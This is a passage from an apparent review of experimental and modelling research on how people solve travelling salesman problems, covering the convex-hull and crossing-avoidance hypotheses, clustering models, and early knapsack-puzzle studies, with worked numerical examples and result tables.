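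The researchers analysed the 28 players who got through all the maps. On average, these players made 230 attempts and practised for 2.6 hours. Their average gap was 3.9 per cent on first attempts and 1.2 per cent on last attempts. The two averages cover slightly different maps, since players often stopped after one attempt, and a player's last tour was not always their best. The players were also a selected group, because the entry rule excluded anyone who could not get within 5 per cent on every map. Still, 1.2 per cent is far below the WeChat players' 6 to 11 per cent, and many of the Chilean maps were similar in size to the WeChat maps.

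To see how players improved, Acuña and Parada compared each new attempt with the player's best tour so far. They calculated the share of kept links that belonged to the shortest tour and subtracted the share of removed links that did. Random changes would score zero on average, but the players scored 0.38, so they tended to keep good links and replace bad ones. The score fell with further attempts on the same map, which suggests that players gradually ran out of ideas.

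One player found the shortest tour of a map in 16 attempts. On the same map, the best of 1,000 runs of simulated annealing took about 1,600 steps, even though the researchers restricted it to tours that had no crossings and followed the convex hull. The player needed far fewer complete tours, but the 16 attempts don't include any tours the player tried mentally, and a computer can take 1,600 such steps in a fraction of a second.

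Finalists who made more attempts ended with smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.96 on a power-law fit). However, they chose how often to try, so keener or more able players may have practised more. The maps also came in order of increasing difficulty, so it is unclear whether practice helped with maps that a player had never seen.

### Combining many people's tours

Yi and colleagues used the tours of 101 people on three maps, of 30, 60 and 90 cities, to find out how much a group knows that its members do not. Their main method has three steps:

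1. For each pair of cities, calculate the share of people who linked them directly.
2. Turn these shares into costs, so that popular links are cheap and unpopular ones expensive.
3. Have a TSP program find the round trip with the lowest total cost.

The program never receives the positions of the cities or the distances between them. It can produce a good tour only if the good links are more popular than the bad ones. A simpler method selects the one human tour that shares the most links with everybody else's. The gaps were:

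| Cities | Average person | Best person | Most typical tour | Combined tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 60 | 10.2% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 90 | 9.6% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 0% |
| All three maps | 9.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

Different people drew the best tours on different maps, so the best individual's average over all three, 2.4 per cent, is higher than any single figure in that column. The combined tour beat all 101 people on the 60-city and 90-city maps, and on the 90-city map it was the shortest possible. People's mistakes must therefore differ enough to cancel out, because detours that everybody made would be popular enough to survive into the combined tour.

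The 0.2 per cent is a best case, because the researchers tried many formulas for turning popularity into cost and reported the one that produced the shortest tours. The worst formula gave an average gap of 5.6 per cent, and 13.8 per cent on the 90-city map, where it did worse than the average person. The typical-tour method has no such settings to adjust, so its 2.8 per cent is a safer estimate of how well a group can do. Only one of the 101 people did better than that.

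The estimated room for improvement on these maps depends heavily on the human baseline. A machine that always found the shortest tour would improve on the average person by 9.3 percentage points, on the best person by 2.4 and on the combined tour by 0.2. The combined tour already relies on help from a TSP program.

### When distances are not straight lines

In all the experiments so far, cities that look close together are also a short trip apart. Walwyn and Navarro (2010), in *Minimal paths in the city block*, changed this slightly by measuring distance along a grid of streets, so that a trip of three blocks east and four blocks north counts as seven blocks instead of five. People still came close to the best tours, though they did slightly better with straight-line distances. They also adapted their tours to each distance rule. Saalweachter and Pizlo, in *Non-Euclidean Traveling Salesman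 Problem*, put barriers on the map and found that people drew near-optimal tours when the barriers were simple and left the overall layout of the problem unchanged.

Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system*, made a larger change. They gave 91 students 30 maps of 50 cities each. For some students, half of the cities were red and half blue, and a link between cities of different colours counted as twice its length. A detour could therefore count as shorter than a direct trip. Suppose a blue city lies 5 cm from a red one, and a second red city lies between them, 4 cm from the first. The direct trip from the first red city to the blue one counts as 10 cm, but going through the second red city counts as 4 + 2 = 6 cm.

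Another group saw the same coloured maps but could ignore the colours, which tests whether the colours alone are distracting. The researchers also ran a pyramid model, a computer model of vision that groups the cities into clusters and works from a coarse tour to a detailed one. The model always used straight-line distances. The average gaps were:

| Maps | People | Pyramid model |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | 12.6% | 14.2% |
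| Two colours, no extra cost | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Two colours, double cost for switching | 20.7% | 34.5% |

The colours themselves made no difference, but the switching cost raised the human gap by about 8 percentage points. People still did much better than a model that ignored the cost, so they must have partly accounted for it. The researchers suggest that people solve ordinary maps largely by eye and need slower, less effective reasoning when the costs are not visible as distances.

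People differ more on such problems. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues used the same kind of two-colour map and reported gaps ranging from 3 to 32 per cent in a May 2026 conference talk, *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*. Several participants visited all the cities of one colour and then all those of the other, which takes only two switches. One participant averaged 22 switches per map. The 3 per cent gap shows that people can find good answers even on these maps, but the average person falls much further short than on an ordinary map. A delivery round with tolls, one-way streets and appointment times may be more like a two-colour map than an ordinary one.

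Even with ordinary distances, performance depends on which tour people are asked to find. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, asked people to find the longest tour instead of the shortest. The number of possible tours is the same, but people did significantly worse, and a simple rule of always going to the furthest unvisited city beat them. The physical size of the map seems to matter less. Blaser and Wilber (2013), in *A comparison of human performance in figural and navigational versions*, compared tours drawn on paper with tours people walked around a room and found no overall difference.

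## Evidence that people follow the outer boundary or avoid crossed lines

Psychologists have proposed two simple strategies that could explain how people draw good tours while ignoring almost all possible ones. The convex-hull hypothesis is that people start from the outline of the dots and work inwards, and the crossing-avoidance hypothesis is that they try not to draw lines that cross. Both strategies rely on facts about flat maps, so if either hypothesis is right, skill at drawing tours may not carry over to other hard problems.

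MacGregor and Ormerod proposed the convex-hull hypothesis in 1996. They suggested that people automatically see the outline of the points, use it as a first draft of the tour, and then only have to fit in the interior points. In *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000) compare this to stretching a rubber band around the outer points and then pulling it over the interior points one at a time, as if they were pegs on a board.

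### Cheapest insertion on six cities

The rubber-band procedure needs a rule for choosing the next peg and the stretch of band to pull over it. One such rule is cheapest insertion. If the tour currently goes straight from i to j, then visiting k on the way adds

d(i, k) + d(k, j) − d(i, j),

where d is the straight-line distance. At each step the procedure picks the city and the position that add the least.

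Take six cities, with coordinates in kilometres: A (0, 0), B (8, 0), C (8, 7), D (0, 7), E (4, 3) and F (5, 4). The hull is the rectangle ABCD, which is 30 km round, and E and F lie inside it. The added distances are:

| Side | Adding E | Adding F |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 + 5 − 8 = 2.00 | 6.40 + 5 − 8 = 3.40 |
| B to C | 5 + 5.66 − 7 = 3.66 | 5 + 4.24 − 7 = 2.24 |
| C to D | 5.66 + 5.66 − 8 = 3.31 | 4.24 + 5.83 − 8 = 2.07 |
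| D to A | 5.66 + 5 − 7 = 3.66 | 5.83 + 6.40 − 7 = 5.23 |

The smallest entry is 2.00, so E goes between A and B, which creates the links A–E and E–B. Putting F between E and B now adds 1.41 + 5 − 5 = 1.41 km, less than any other position. The finished tour is A–E–F–B–C–D–A, which is 33.41 km long.

The shortest tour is A–B–C–F–E–D–A, at 33.31 km. F lies on the straight line from C to E, so visiting it between them adds no distance. The procedure did not find this tour because it set E's position before F's, but its tour is only 0.3 per cent longer.

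People usually draw one link after another, but this procedure jumps around the map. MacGregor and colleagues therefore built a version that starts at a random point and travels round the hull in one direction. At each link, it considers the interior point that would add the least distance there, and includes it unless it would add less distance at another link. On the six cities, the model produces the 33.41 km tour again when it starts at A and heads for B, and the shortest tour when it starts at C and heads for D. It can therefore produce different tours of the same map, as people do.

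The original procedure, without the random start, beat the average person in the 1996 experiments. Its average gap was 0.9 per cent on the 10-city maps and 4.1 per cent on the 20-city maps, compared with 3.8 and 6.3 per cent for the average person. The best human tours had smaller gaps, 0 and 1.5 per cent, but each was the best of 45 or 20 people's attempts, while the procedure made only one.

### Why the shortest tour has no crossings

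Suppose a tour goes from P to Q and later from R to S, and these two links cross at a point X. Remove both links and join P to R and Q to S instead. The result is still a single loop, with the stretch between Q and R now running backwards. A straight line is the shortest way between two points, so

d(P, R) ≤ d(P, X) + d(X, R) and d(Q, S) ≤ d(Q, X) + d(X, S).

The four distances on the right add up to the combined length of the two old links, so the new links cannot be longer. They are shorter unless all four cities lie on one line. For four cities at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle, replacing the two 5 km diagonals with the two 3 km sides cuts an 18 km tour to 14 km.

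Removing one crossing can create others, but every replacement shortens the tour, so no tour can come up twice. Since the number of tours is finite, the process must end with a tour that has no crossings.

A tour without crossings also has to visit the hull points in order. Suppose a tour of the six cities went from A through E to C before visiting B or D. The path A–E–C would cut the rectangle in two, with B on one side and D on the other, so the rest of the tour would have to cross that path to visit both. The same argument works for any hull.

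A tour that visits the corners in order can still cross itself. In the tour A–F–B–C–E–D–A, for example, the link from E to D crosses the link from A to F.

### The 2003 reanalysis

In the 1996 experiments, 449 of the 455 tours visited the hull points in order, as the convex-hull hypothesis predicts. But 444 of these tours had no crossings, and a tour without crossings always visits the hull points in order, whatever strategy people use. In 2003 Iris van Rooij, Ulrike Stege and Alissa Schactman argued that only tours with crossings could provide separate evidence of hull-following. Five of the 11 tours with crossings followed the hull.

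They then collected the tours from seven experiments. Of 1,826 tours, 117 had crossings, and 45 of those (38 per cent) followed the hull. The share in individual experiments ranged from zero to 83 per cent. The three researchers concluded that there was no evidence for the convex-hull hypothesis and proposed instead that people avoid crossings because they can see that a crossing wastes distance. They also found 16 tours with a curved detour drawn to avoid crossing a line. Some volunteers may have thought that crossings were against the rules.

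The 38 per cent is hard to interpret because it isn't clear what share to expect from someone who avoids most crossings and ignores the hull. The share is high compared with random order, which would put six hull points in the right sequence only once in 60 times. But people's tours are far from random, and a single mistake among the interior points can leave the order of the hull points intact.

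### Tests of the two hypotheses

MacGregor, Edward Chronicle and Ormerod replied in 2004 that avoiding crossings is not enough to produce good tours. For each of six 10-city maps, a computer drew 100 random tours without crossings. The average gap for these tours ranged from 14.6 to 21.4 per cent across the maps, compared with 0.8 to 3.8 per cent for people and 0 to 4.8 per cent for the hull model.

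Mathematical results support this point. *Approximation Ineffectiveness of a Tour-Untangling Heuristic* (2023) describes maps on which a tour without crossings is almost as bad as any tour can be. Even on random maps, the longest crossing-free tour can exceed the shortest tour by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of cities. Typical results are better. When a program removed crossings from random tours until none were left, the ratio of the resulting length to the estimated shortest length stayed roughly constant as the maps grew. Van Rooij's team had also never proposed that people only avoid crossings. Someone who also prefers short links could find a much shorter tour than a random crossing-free one.

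The 2004 reply included an experiment that varied the total number of cities separately from the number inside the hull. The average gaps of the 21 people analysed were:

| Map | 5 interior cities | 15 interior cities |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cities | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| 40 cities | 5.4% | 8.2% |

The number of interior cities made a significant difference and the total number of cities did not, as the convex-hull hypothesis predicts. However, many of the maps looked roughly circular, which may have made the outline unusually easy to follow. Vickers, Lee, Dry and Hughes (2003) varied the number of hull points and the number of potential crossings. According to a summary in *Planning Your Route* (Sengupta, Mariescu-Istodor and Fränti, 2018), people did worse when more cities lay on the hull. This is evidence against the hypothesis, which predicts that extra hull points should add almost no difficulty.

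Another of the 2004 experiments used maps on which some of the dots formed a smooth curve. Continuing along the curve led to a crossing. Of 101 people, 37 drew tours with crossed lines, compared with about 6 per cent of tours in earlier work. The share was 48 per cent on a map with a faint outline and 25 per cent on one with a clearer outline. All 37 tours also visited the dots on the hull out of order, so a smooth curve can override both the tendency to avoid crossings and the tendency to follow the outer boundary.

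People seem to avoid crossings while they can. In the experiment with 20 and 40 cities, 13 tours had crossings, and in 11 of them the crossing came on the last line. On the 20-city maps, the crossing had become unavoidable by about the eighth line on average. The 2004 researchers accepted this as a sign that people use a local rule against crossings as well as following the hull.

### Children's tours

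If people see the hull automatically, young children should follow it too. In *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?* (2006), van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues gave 15 random maps of 5, 10 or 15 cities to 7-year-olds, 12-year-olds and university students to find out how much of the skill comes from perception. They assumed that the three groups see patterns of dots in the same way but differ in their ability to reason about them.

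| Group | Average gap | Tours with crossings | Crossed tours that followed the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-year-olds | 6.3% | 19.4% | 19% of 52 |
| 12-year-olds | 3.6% | 7.6% | 58% of 26 |
| Students | 2.0% | 3.7% | 70% of 10 |

The crossings in this table include visiting a city twice and going back along a link. Even the youngest group avoided them far more often than would be expected by chance. The 7-year-olds made no crossings in 83 per cent of their tours of 10-city maps, whereas at most 0.2 per cent of all possible tours of such a map are free of them. The improvement with age suggests that reasoning also helps.

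Most of the youngest children's crossed tours did not follow the hull, which is evidence against the idea that people follow it automatically. The percentages for the older groups are based on too few tours to be reliable. However, the number of indentations in the same children's tours supports the convex-hull hypothesis. An indentation is a place where the tour leaves the hull to visit interior cities before reaching the next hull point. Someone who works inwards from the outline should make few of them, whereas someone who only avoids crossings has no reason to make fewer. The 7-year-olds' tours had significantly fewer indentations than the shortest possible tours, and the older groups showed a weaker tendency in the same direction.

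### Indentations, starting points and open paths

People's tours may have few indentations only because they are close to the shortest tour, which has few itself. To test for a separate preference, MacGregor (2012), in *Indentations and Starting Points in Traveling Sales Tour Problems*, moved one city on a 10-city map until two tours with different numbers of indentations were equally short, to within 0.25 per cent. Twenty volunteers drew one of these two tours 60 times in all, and 41 of those times they drew the one with fewer indentations. They also started on the hull 71 per cent of the time, although only half of the cities were there. When the same volunteers compared finished tours, they did not judge those with fewer indentations to be shorter, so the preference probably comes from how people build a tour rather than from a deliberate strategy. The maps were small, however, and in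 data from 2026 human tours follow the hull less than the shortest tours do.

The hypotheses also differ on open paths, where people cross the map without returning. If people rely on a loop round the outside, removing the return trip should make the task harder. *A Comparison of Heuristic and Human Performance on Open Versions* (MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod, 2006) reports that people did worse on open paths in three of four experiments. Average gaps were 6 to 10 per cent for open paths and 3 to 5 per cent for closed tours of the same maps.

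They also compared three simple programs with the most common human path on each of 12 open maps. A hull-based program matched that path exactly on five maps, a program that always went to the nearest unvisited city matched it on one, and a crossing-avoidance program matched it on none. The crossing-avoidance program swept across the map from one side to the other, and the researchers acknowledged that there are many other ways to avoid crossings.

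The convex-hull hypothesis has done better than crossing avoidance alone on indentations and open paths, but the results on the number of hull points conflict. Sengupta and colleagues doubt that people mentally construct hulls and say it is still unknown which algorithm comes closest to human behaviour. Similar tour lengths cannot show which algorithm that is, because any good heuristic will produce tours about as long as people's.

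### Problems without a picture

Both strategies work because distances on the map are straight lines, and they can mislead people when links are measured differently, as on the two-colour maps, where a link between cities of different colours counts double. If opposite corners of the same 3 km by 4 km rectangle share a colour, every side joins two colours, so the tour along the edges counts as 28 km. The tour that uses both diagonals and the two 3 km sides counts as 5 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 22 km. It has a crossing and breaks the hull order, yet it is the shortest of the three possible tours, and the crossing-free one is the longest. Sajedinia and colleagues found crossings in the tours people drew under this rule, so people can at least partly set aside the habit of avoiding them.

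People's near-optimal tours on flat maps are a poor baseline for human performance on knapsack problems or lists of true-or-false conditions, which have no outline and no lines that could cross. Computers can use a more general version of uncrossing, a heuristic called 2-opt, which replaces any two links of a tour with a different pair whenever that shortens the tour. It needs only a table of distances, and *Approximation Ineffectiveness of a Tour-Untangling Heuristic* notes that it is extremely effective even on travelling salesman problems where crossings have no meaning.

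## Computer models in which people group the cities first

Another explanation for people's good tours is that they see the dots in groups, plan a rough route from group to group and settle the details as they draw. Several psychologists have turned this idea into computer programs. The idea doesn't depend on an outline or on avoiding crossed lines, so it might also explain how people handle other problems that split into nearly separate parts.

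### What grouping saves and what it can cost

Suppose a map has 30 cities in five groups of six. Six cities can be visited in 6! = 720 orders, so a program has 5 × 720 = 3,600 orders to check within the groups, plus 4!/2 = 12 round trips through the groups. Without the groups, there are 29!/2 tours, or about 4.4 × 10³⁰. The program must also decide where to enter and leave each group. If it keeps the shortest path for every pair of entry and exit cities, comparing all the ways of joining the groups takes only about 50,000 more steps.

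This method finds the shortest tour that visits all the cities in one group before moving to the next, but the shortest tour of the map may enter a group twice. For example, suppose two cities lie 14 km apart, one due north of the other, and two more lie 24 km west and 24 km east of the midpoint between them. Each outer city is then 25 km from both middle cities. The shortest tour runs west, north, east, south and back to the west, a total of 100 km, and enters the middle pair twice. Both tours that visit the middle cities consecutively are 25 + 14 + 25 + 48 = 112 km long.

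A program can avoid this loss by using the groups only for a first draft of the tour. The draft goes from the western town to the centre of the middle pair, then to the eastern town and back. The program then removes the centre and inserts the two middle towns one at a time, each where it adds the least distance. The first town adds 25 + 25 − 48 = 2 km to one of the two legs between the outer towns. The second would add 14 km beside the first but only 2 km on the other leg, so the program puts it there and gets the 100 km tour.

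### The pyramid model and its successors

Graham, Joshi and Pizlo (2000), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem: A Hierarchical Model*, built the first well-known model of this kind. A pyramid, in vision research, is a stack of copies of one picture, sharp at the bottom and more blurred towards the top. Kong and Schunn (2007), in *Global vs. local information processing in visual/spatial problem solving*, describe the steps:

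1. Blur the map by different amounts, so that nearby cities merge into bright patches.
2. Treat the brightest point of each patch as a city. The top layer has three such points and therefore only one possible tour.
3. Go down one layer and insert its points into the tour, brightest first, each where it adds the least distance.
4. Repeat until the tour visits the real cities.

Inserting the cities takes a number of steps that grows as n² if the model checks every link in the tour for each city, but only in proportion to n if it checks a fixed number of nearby links. The model's average gap and its share of shortest tours were statistically equivalent to those of the volunteers. With only six volunteers, however, the comparison could have missed sizeable differences.

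Best (2005), in *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem*, objected that people build a tour link by link, but the pyramid does not. Kong and Schunn objected that a person would have to remember several layers of points and lines that are not on the screen, which is probably too much for working memory, the small store of information people can keep in mind at once.

Pizlo, Stefanov and colleagues (2006), in *Traveling Salesman Problem: A Foveating Pyramid Model*, presented a version that draws one link at a time. They named it after the fovea, the small part of the retina that sees fine detail. The program first blurs the map and cuts it along the darkest vertical or horizontal strip. It repeats this with less blur until every city is on its own. It then starts from a random city and plans the tour in detail only around that city, while distant groups remain single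 points. As its simulated gaze moves along the tour, the groups ahead split into smaller ones. The program inserts each new group where it adds the least distance, but tries only positions within k places of the current city. The work usually grows as n log n, but as n² in the worst case and in the version the researchers ran.

To test the model, five people, including three who wrote the paper, each drew tours on 100 maps of 6 to 50 cities. For each person and map, the researchers ran the model with values of k from 0 to 8 and kept the run whose gap was closest to the person's. Because the model had several attempts at matching each tour, a good match in average length is not surprising. The model also found the shortest tour as often as people did, but this is not separate evidence, because the runs were chosen to match people's gaps and only the shortest tour has a gap of zero.

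Pizlo and Stefanov (2013), in *Solving Large Problems with a Small Working Memory*, addressed the objection that the pyramid account requires more memory than people have. Their program draws near-optimal tours in linear time while storing information about as few as two to five groups at a time. People's limited memory is therefore no reason to reject the pyramid account, though other strategies that need little memory are also possible.

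### Two rival models

Best's model separates planning from drawing. It places a bump over each city, with a wider bump where the nearest neighbour is further away, and adds the bumps together. Cities that share a high enough ridge form a group. The model draws the convex hull of the groups, then inserts any groups that lie inside it. This orders the groups but not the cities.

The model then takes at most six cities from the next few groups and finds the shortest path through them to the last one, which means comparing at most 120 orders. It draws only the first link of that path, discards the rest and searches again from the new city. Because each search covers at most six cities, the time for the whole tour grows roughly linearly with the number of cities.

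| Map | Average human gap | Model's average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random cities | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 20 random cities | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 30 random cities | 5.0% | 7.4% |

The model's tours deteriorated faster than people's as maps grew, going from better than people's on the smallest maps to worse on the largest. The model matched people's times more closely. Best allowed 0.3 seconds per city for the initial plan, 0.9 seconds for each path the model considered and 0.3 seconds for each move. The resulting predictions fell within the margin of error of people's average times on almost every map.

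Kong and Schunn proposed a simpler model that uses K-means, a standard procedure for dividing points into K groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. The model draws a smooth closed curve through the centres, finds the point on the curve nearest to each city and visits the cities in the order of those points. A person would need to remember only the curve. Kong and Schunn assume that the visual system can group the cities and sketch the curve in nearly constant time, which leaves a final step that takes linear time.

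They compared five models with ten people on 20 maps of 10 to 100 cities. The last column below shows the correlation between how often each model linked each pair of cities and how often people did, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Model | Average gap relative to people's | Total crossings (people: 2.3) | Match with people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means and curve | 4 points higher | 2.8 | 0.89 |
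| Hull, travelling in one direction | About equal | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| Nearest unvisited city | 17 points higher | 110 | 0.83 |
| Hull, cheapest insertion | 1 point lower | 6 | 0.78 |
| Pyramid | 2 points higher | 14 | 0.77 |

The last column is a weak test. Going to the nearest unvisited city produced 110 crossings and very long tours but still scored 0.83. One reason is that neither people nor programs ever link most pairs of cities. A map of 50 cities has 1,225 pairs and a tour uses only 50, so any program that prefers short links will agree with people about most of the rest. The top three models also include a random element, so the researchers could average many tours, much as they averaged the tours of ten people. The other two models produce one tour per map, which puts the pyramid at a disadvantage unrelated to whether people group cities.

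### Hiding or blurring the map

Kong and Schunn also tested whether people need to see the whole map. One set of volunteers saw every city throughout. A second set saw the whole map first, made notes and chose an order for the groups of cities, but saw only one group at a time while drawing. A third set saw only one group at a time from the start.

| What people saw | Average gap | Thinking time |
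|---|---|---|
| Whole map throughout | 5% | 76 s |
| Whole map first, then one group at a time | 11% | 54 s |
| One group at a time | 16% | 42 s |

Knowing the overall layout helps, but the difference between 11 and 16 per cent could have two causes. The people who saw a preview remembered something about the map, and they had also chosen the order of the groups.

Best blurred the whole map except the area around the mouse pointer, and people did no worse than on a sharp map. On random maps of 20 cities, their average gap was 2.7 per cent with blurring and 4.1 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Blurring hides the exact positions of distant cities but leaves the groups visible. Together, the two experiments fit the idea that people rely on a rough view of the whole map and need detail only nearby.

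### Whether people's tours follow their own groups

If people group the cities before they draw, each person's tour should follow the groups that person sees. This requires people to see stable groups. In *Clustering as a precursor to efficient and near-optimal solution of small instances* (2020), Marupudi, Rao and colleagues asked 42 people to group 56 sets of 15 to 40 points on two occasions and found that their groupings were generally consistent. Tours are fairly consistent too. In *The role of clustering in the efficient solution of small Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2021), people's two tours of the same map shared 77 per cent of their links on average, although half of the maps were upside down the second time.

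Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2022), in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, compared each person's groups with the same person's tours. In their experiment, 67 students circled the groups they saw in 40 sets of 10 to 30 points. After five minutes of arithmetic, they drew tours of the same 40 sets. For a tour of n points with c groups and t links between different groups, the researchers calculated

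(t − c) / (n − c).

A score of 0 means that the tour finishes each group before moving to the next, and 1 means that every link leads to a different group. With 20 points in five groups, a tour with eight links between groups scores 3/15 = 0.2.

The score was exactly 0 in 52 per cent of cases. It was 0 in 43 per cent of cases with evenly dispersed points, which implies about 61 per cent for clustered ones. Random tours almost never scored 0, as expected, since with 30 points in five groups of six, only about one tour in 2 × 10¹⁵ visits the points of each group consecutively.

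Random tours are a weak comparison, however, because they are also far longer than people's tours. The researchers also compared people's tours with the shortest possible ones, computed by an exact program that does not use people's groups. On clustered maps, the shortest tours followed each person's groups about as closely as the person's own tours did, and on dispersed maps they followed the groups more closely. Any method that produces short tours will therefore tend to follow the groups, whether or not it uses them. A person who worked inwards from the hull might score 0 just as often as one who grouped the cities first.

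The drawing times are better evidence of grouping. After allowing for the distance the mouse had to travel, people took at least 50 milliseconds longer to move to a new group than to stay in the same one. The hull and crossing-avoidance hypotheses don't obviously explain this pause. But everyone had circled the groups before drawing any tours, which may have encouraged them to think in groups. Having half of the people draw the tours first would remove this doubt.

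An October 2025 talk, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, repeated the proposal and the same 52 per cent figure, apparently from the same experiment, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

### Clustered and regular maps

Another way to test grouping models is to vary how strongly the cities cluster. Dry, Preiss and Wagemans (2012), in *Clustering, Randomness, and Regularity*, measured clustering by dividing the average distance from each city to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected on a random map. They made maps of 49 cities with ratios of 0.62 (clustered), 1.00 (random) and 1.38 (regular), and kept the numbers of hull points and potential crossings nearly the same across the maps. The tours drawn by 25 people had an average gap of 6.7 per cent. People did best on the clustered maps and worst on the regular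 ones, as expected if they group the cities first, but their solution times did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map.

In *Effects of Cluster Location on Human Performance on the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, MacGregor (2013) showed that people drew faster and better tours when a cluster lay near the edge of the map than when the same cluster lay closer to the middle. The clustered maps in the 2012 experiment may have had more clusters in positions that made the task easier, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from clustering itself.

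Another 25 people in the 2012 experiment tried to join all the cities on the same maps with the shortest possible network, which may branch and need not form a loop. This is the minimum spanning tree problem, which is not NP-hard, and a simple program finds the exact answer quickly. People still drew networks that were 2.0 per cent too long on average, and they took about as long as the people who drew tours. Exponential growth in difficulty therefore cannot be the only cause of human error on these maps.

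### The 2026 comparison

Yan and colleagues used their collection of more than 20 million human tours to compare many models on 50,000 maps of 10 to 24 cities. Five measures of similarity went into their overall score:

- the share of links in common
- the longest stretch of cities visited in the same sequence
- the number of edits needed to turn one list of cities into the other
- the greatest distance between the two routes when traced side by side
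- the agreement in the order of visits

They also scored a randomly chosen human tour of each map against the other people's tours, as a baseline.

| Source of the tour | Links shared with people's tours | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest unvisited city | 43.6% | 0.447 |
| Hull, cheapest insertion | 57.1% | 0.449 |
| Hull, largest angle | 56.1% | 0.445 |
| Another person | 50.3% | 0.547 |
| Shortest tour | 58.0% | 0.592 |
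| Elastic net | 57.2% | 0.593 |
| Best network not trained on human tours | 57.6% | 0.600 |
| Best network trained on human tours | 57.5% | 0.600 |

The classic heuristics, in the first three rows, all had lower overall scores than another person's tour. The two hull heuristics shared more links with people's tours than another person's tour did, but they scored lower on the measures that depend on the order of the list. Elastic net is a program that stretches a ring from the middle of the map towards the cities. It shared almost the same proportion of links as the cheapest-insertion heuristic, 57.2 against 57.1 per cent, but its agreement with people on visiting order was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for cheapest insertion.

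The starting city may explain this difference. Everyone in the experiment started from a marked city, whereas a hull heuristic builds a loop with no natural start. The lists A-B-C-D-E-F and D-E-F-A-B-C describe the same loop, but put 9 of the 15 pairs in the opposite order. The researchers describe a correction for the direction of travel but none for the starting point. The low overall scores are therefore weak evidence against the hull hypothesis.

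The best model without access to human tours was a neural network that reads the positions of the cities and repeatedly picks the next one to visit. The researchers first trained it to copy shortest tours, then used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries tours and receives a higher reward for shorter ones. For each new map, the trained network generated 100 tours and kept the shortest. Its score rose from 0.565 with one tour to 0.593 with ten and 0.600 with 100.

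The shortest tour alone scored 0.592, so the training and sampling added only 0.008. Most of the network's similarity to people seems to come from drawing short tours. The shortest tour resembled people's tours more than those tours resembled one another, probably because people make different mistakes and the shortest tour lies somewhere between their tours.

Yan and colleagues also calculated eight geometric measures of each tour to find differences that the overall score might miss. Four depend mainly on the map: how sharply the tour turns, how much the turns and the lengths of the links vary, and how often the tour goes to a near neighbour. The other four are the optimality gap, the share of crossed links, how closely the tour follows the hull, and how little the 2-opt heuristic could improve it.

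Compared with the shortest tours, human-like tours turned more sharply and followed the hull less, and 2-opt could shorten them more. The network that learned from shortest tours and rewards came closest to the human pattern, with the highest correlation on all eight measures and the smallest average error on seven. On a combined score its correlation was 0.583, which accounts for about a third of the variation between maps.

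The standard in this geometric test was a set of tours from another network of the same design, trained on human tours, which the researchers used instead of the human tours themselves to represent what people have in common. The two networks may share quirks that people lack, which would favour the tested network over the elastic net and the exact program. The study also did not include a pyramid or any other clustering model, so it cannot show whether the network describes people better than a clustering model does.

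### Evidence about the process itself

A program can draw the same tours as people by a different process. The network learned from the shortest tours of 75,000 maps, while the players never found out how long their own tours were. Yan and colleagues suggest that people acquire similar knowledge from simpler problems over their lives, but they did not test this. They also note that the players' long pause before the first move fits with comparing several complete tours. But people would also pause there if they were grouping the cities and planning a rough route, which is how Best interpreted a similar pause.

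Eye movements provide a stricter test of a model, because it can draw the right tour and still predict the wrong eye movements. Kong, Schunn and Wallstrom (2010) compared the eye movements that a model of visual memory predicts with those of people who had different memory capacities. In *The Traveling Eyeball Problem*, Cherian, Haefner and Biro (2026) showed people 5 to 25 dots, each of which vanished once they had looked at it. People were not asked to find a short route, but the paths of their eyes were only 3 to 15 per cent longer than the shortest ones. People may therefore routinely look at things in an efficient order, but the result does not show whether they do this by grouping.

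Grouping can also work beyond ordinary maps if the program measures closeness suitably. On the maps where switching between red and blue cities doubles the distance, Baradaran and colleagues found that a pyramid that grouped cities by position did worse than most people and switched colours too often. A second version first placed the cities in three dimensions, so that the straight-line distances between them roughly matched the distances with the doubling included. It behaved like the people who switched colours only twice, and after adjustments it also matched those who switched more. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025), people's accuracy in a version of the computer game Minesweeper depended on the order of the subproblems and on whether they could write down intermediate results. Splitting up a problem apparently helps people cope with limited memory in logical puzzles too.

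Machines can use the same strategy with far more memory. *DualOpt* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for very large travelling salesman problems that divides the map into a grid, solves the squares in parallel, and then repeatedly merges and improves the partial routes. Even if people group cities, that doesn't suggest their tours are close to the best a machine could find, because a machine can work on thousands of groups at once and go back over every join between them.

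## Experiments with knapsack and satisfiability puzzles

Experiments with knapsack and satisfiability puzzles test how people cope with NP-hard problems without the visual cues of a map. One group at the University of Melbourne ran most of them, and most use puzzles small enough for a computer to check every possible answer.

### Packing ten or twelve items

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack puzzles of 10 or 12 items. Each item appeared on a screen as a square marked with its value and weight. People clicked to add or remove items while the computer kept the running totals. They had two four-minute attempts at each puzzle and earned more for more valuable selections.

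On average, participants submitted selections worth 97.4 per cent of the best possible value, but they found the best selection in only 37.4 per cent of attempts. Individual success rates ranged from 6 to 56 per cent. In each attempt, participants tried about 14 full knapsacks, meaning selections to which no further item could be added, out of an average of 1,381. Trying that many at random would find the best one only about 10 per cent of the time, so participants were searching systematically.

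People who found the best selection often didn't realise it was the best. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31.2 per cent missed it on their second. Some may have forgotten their first selection, although anyone sure it was the best had good reason to remember it.

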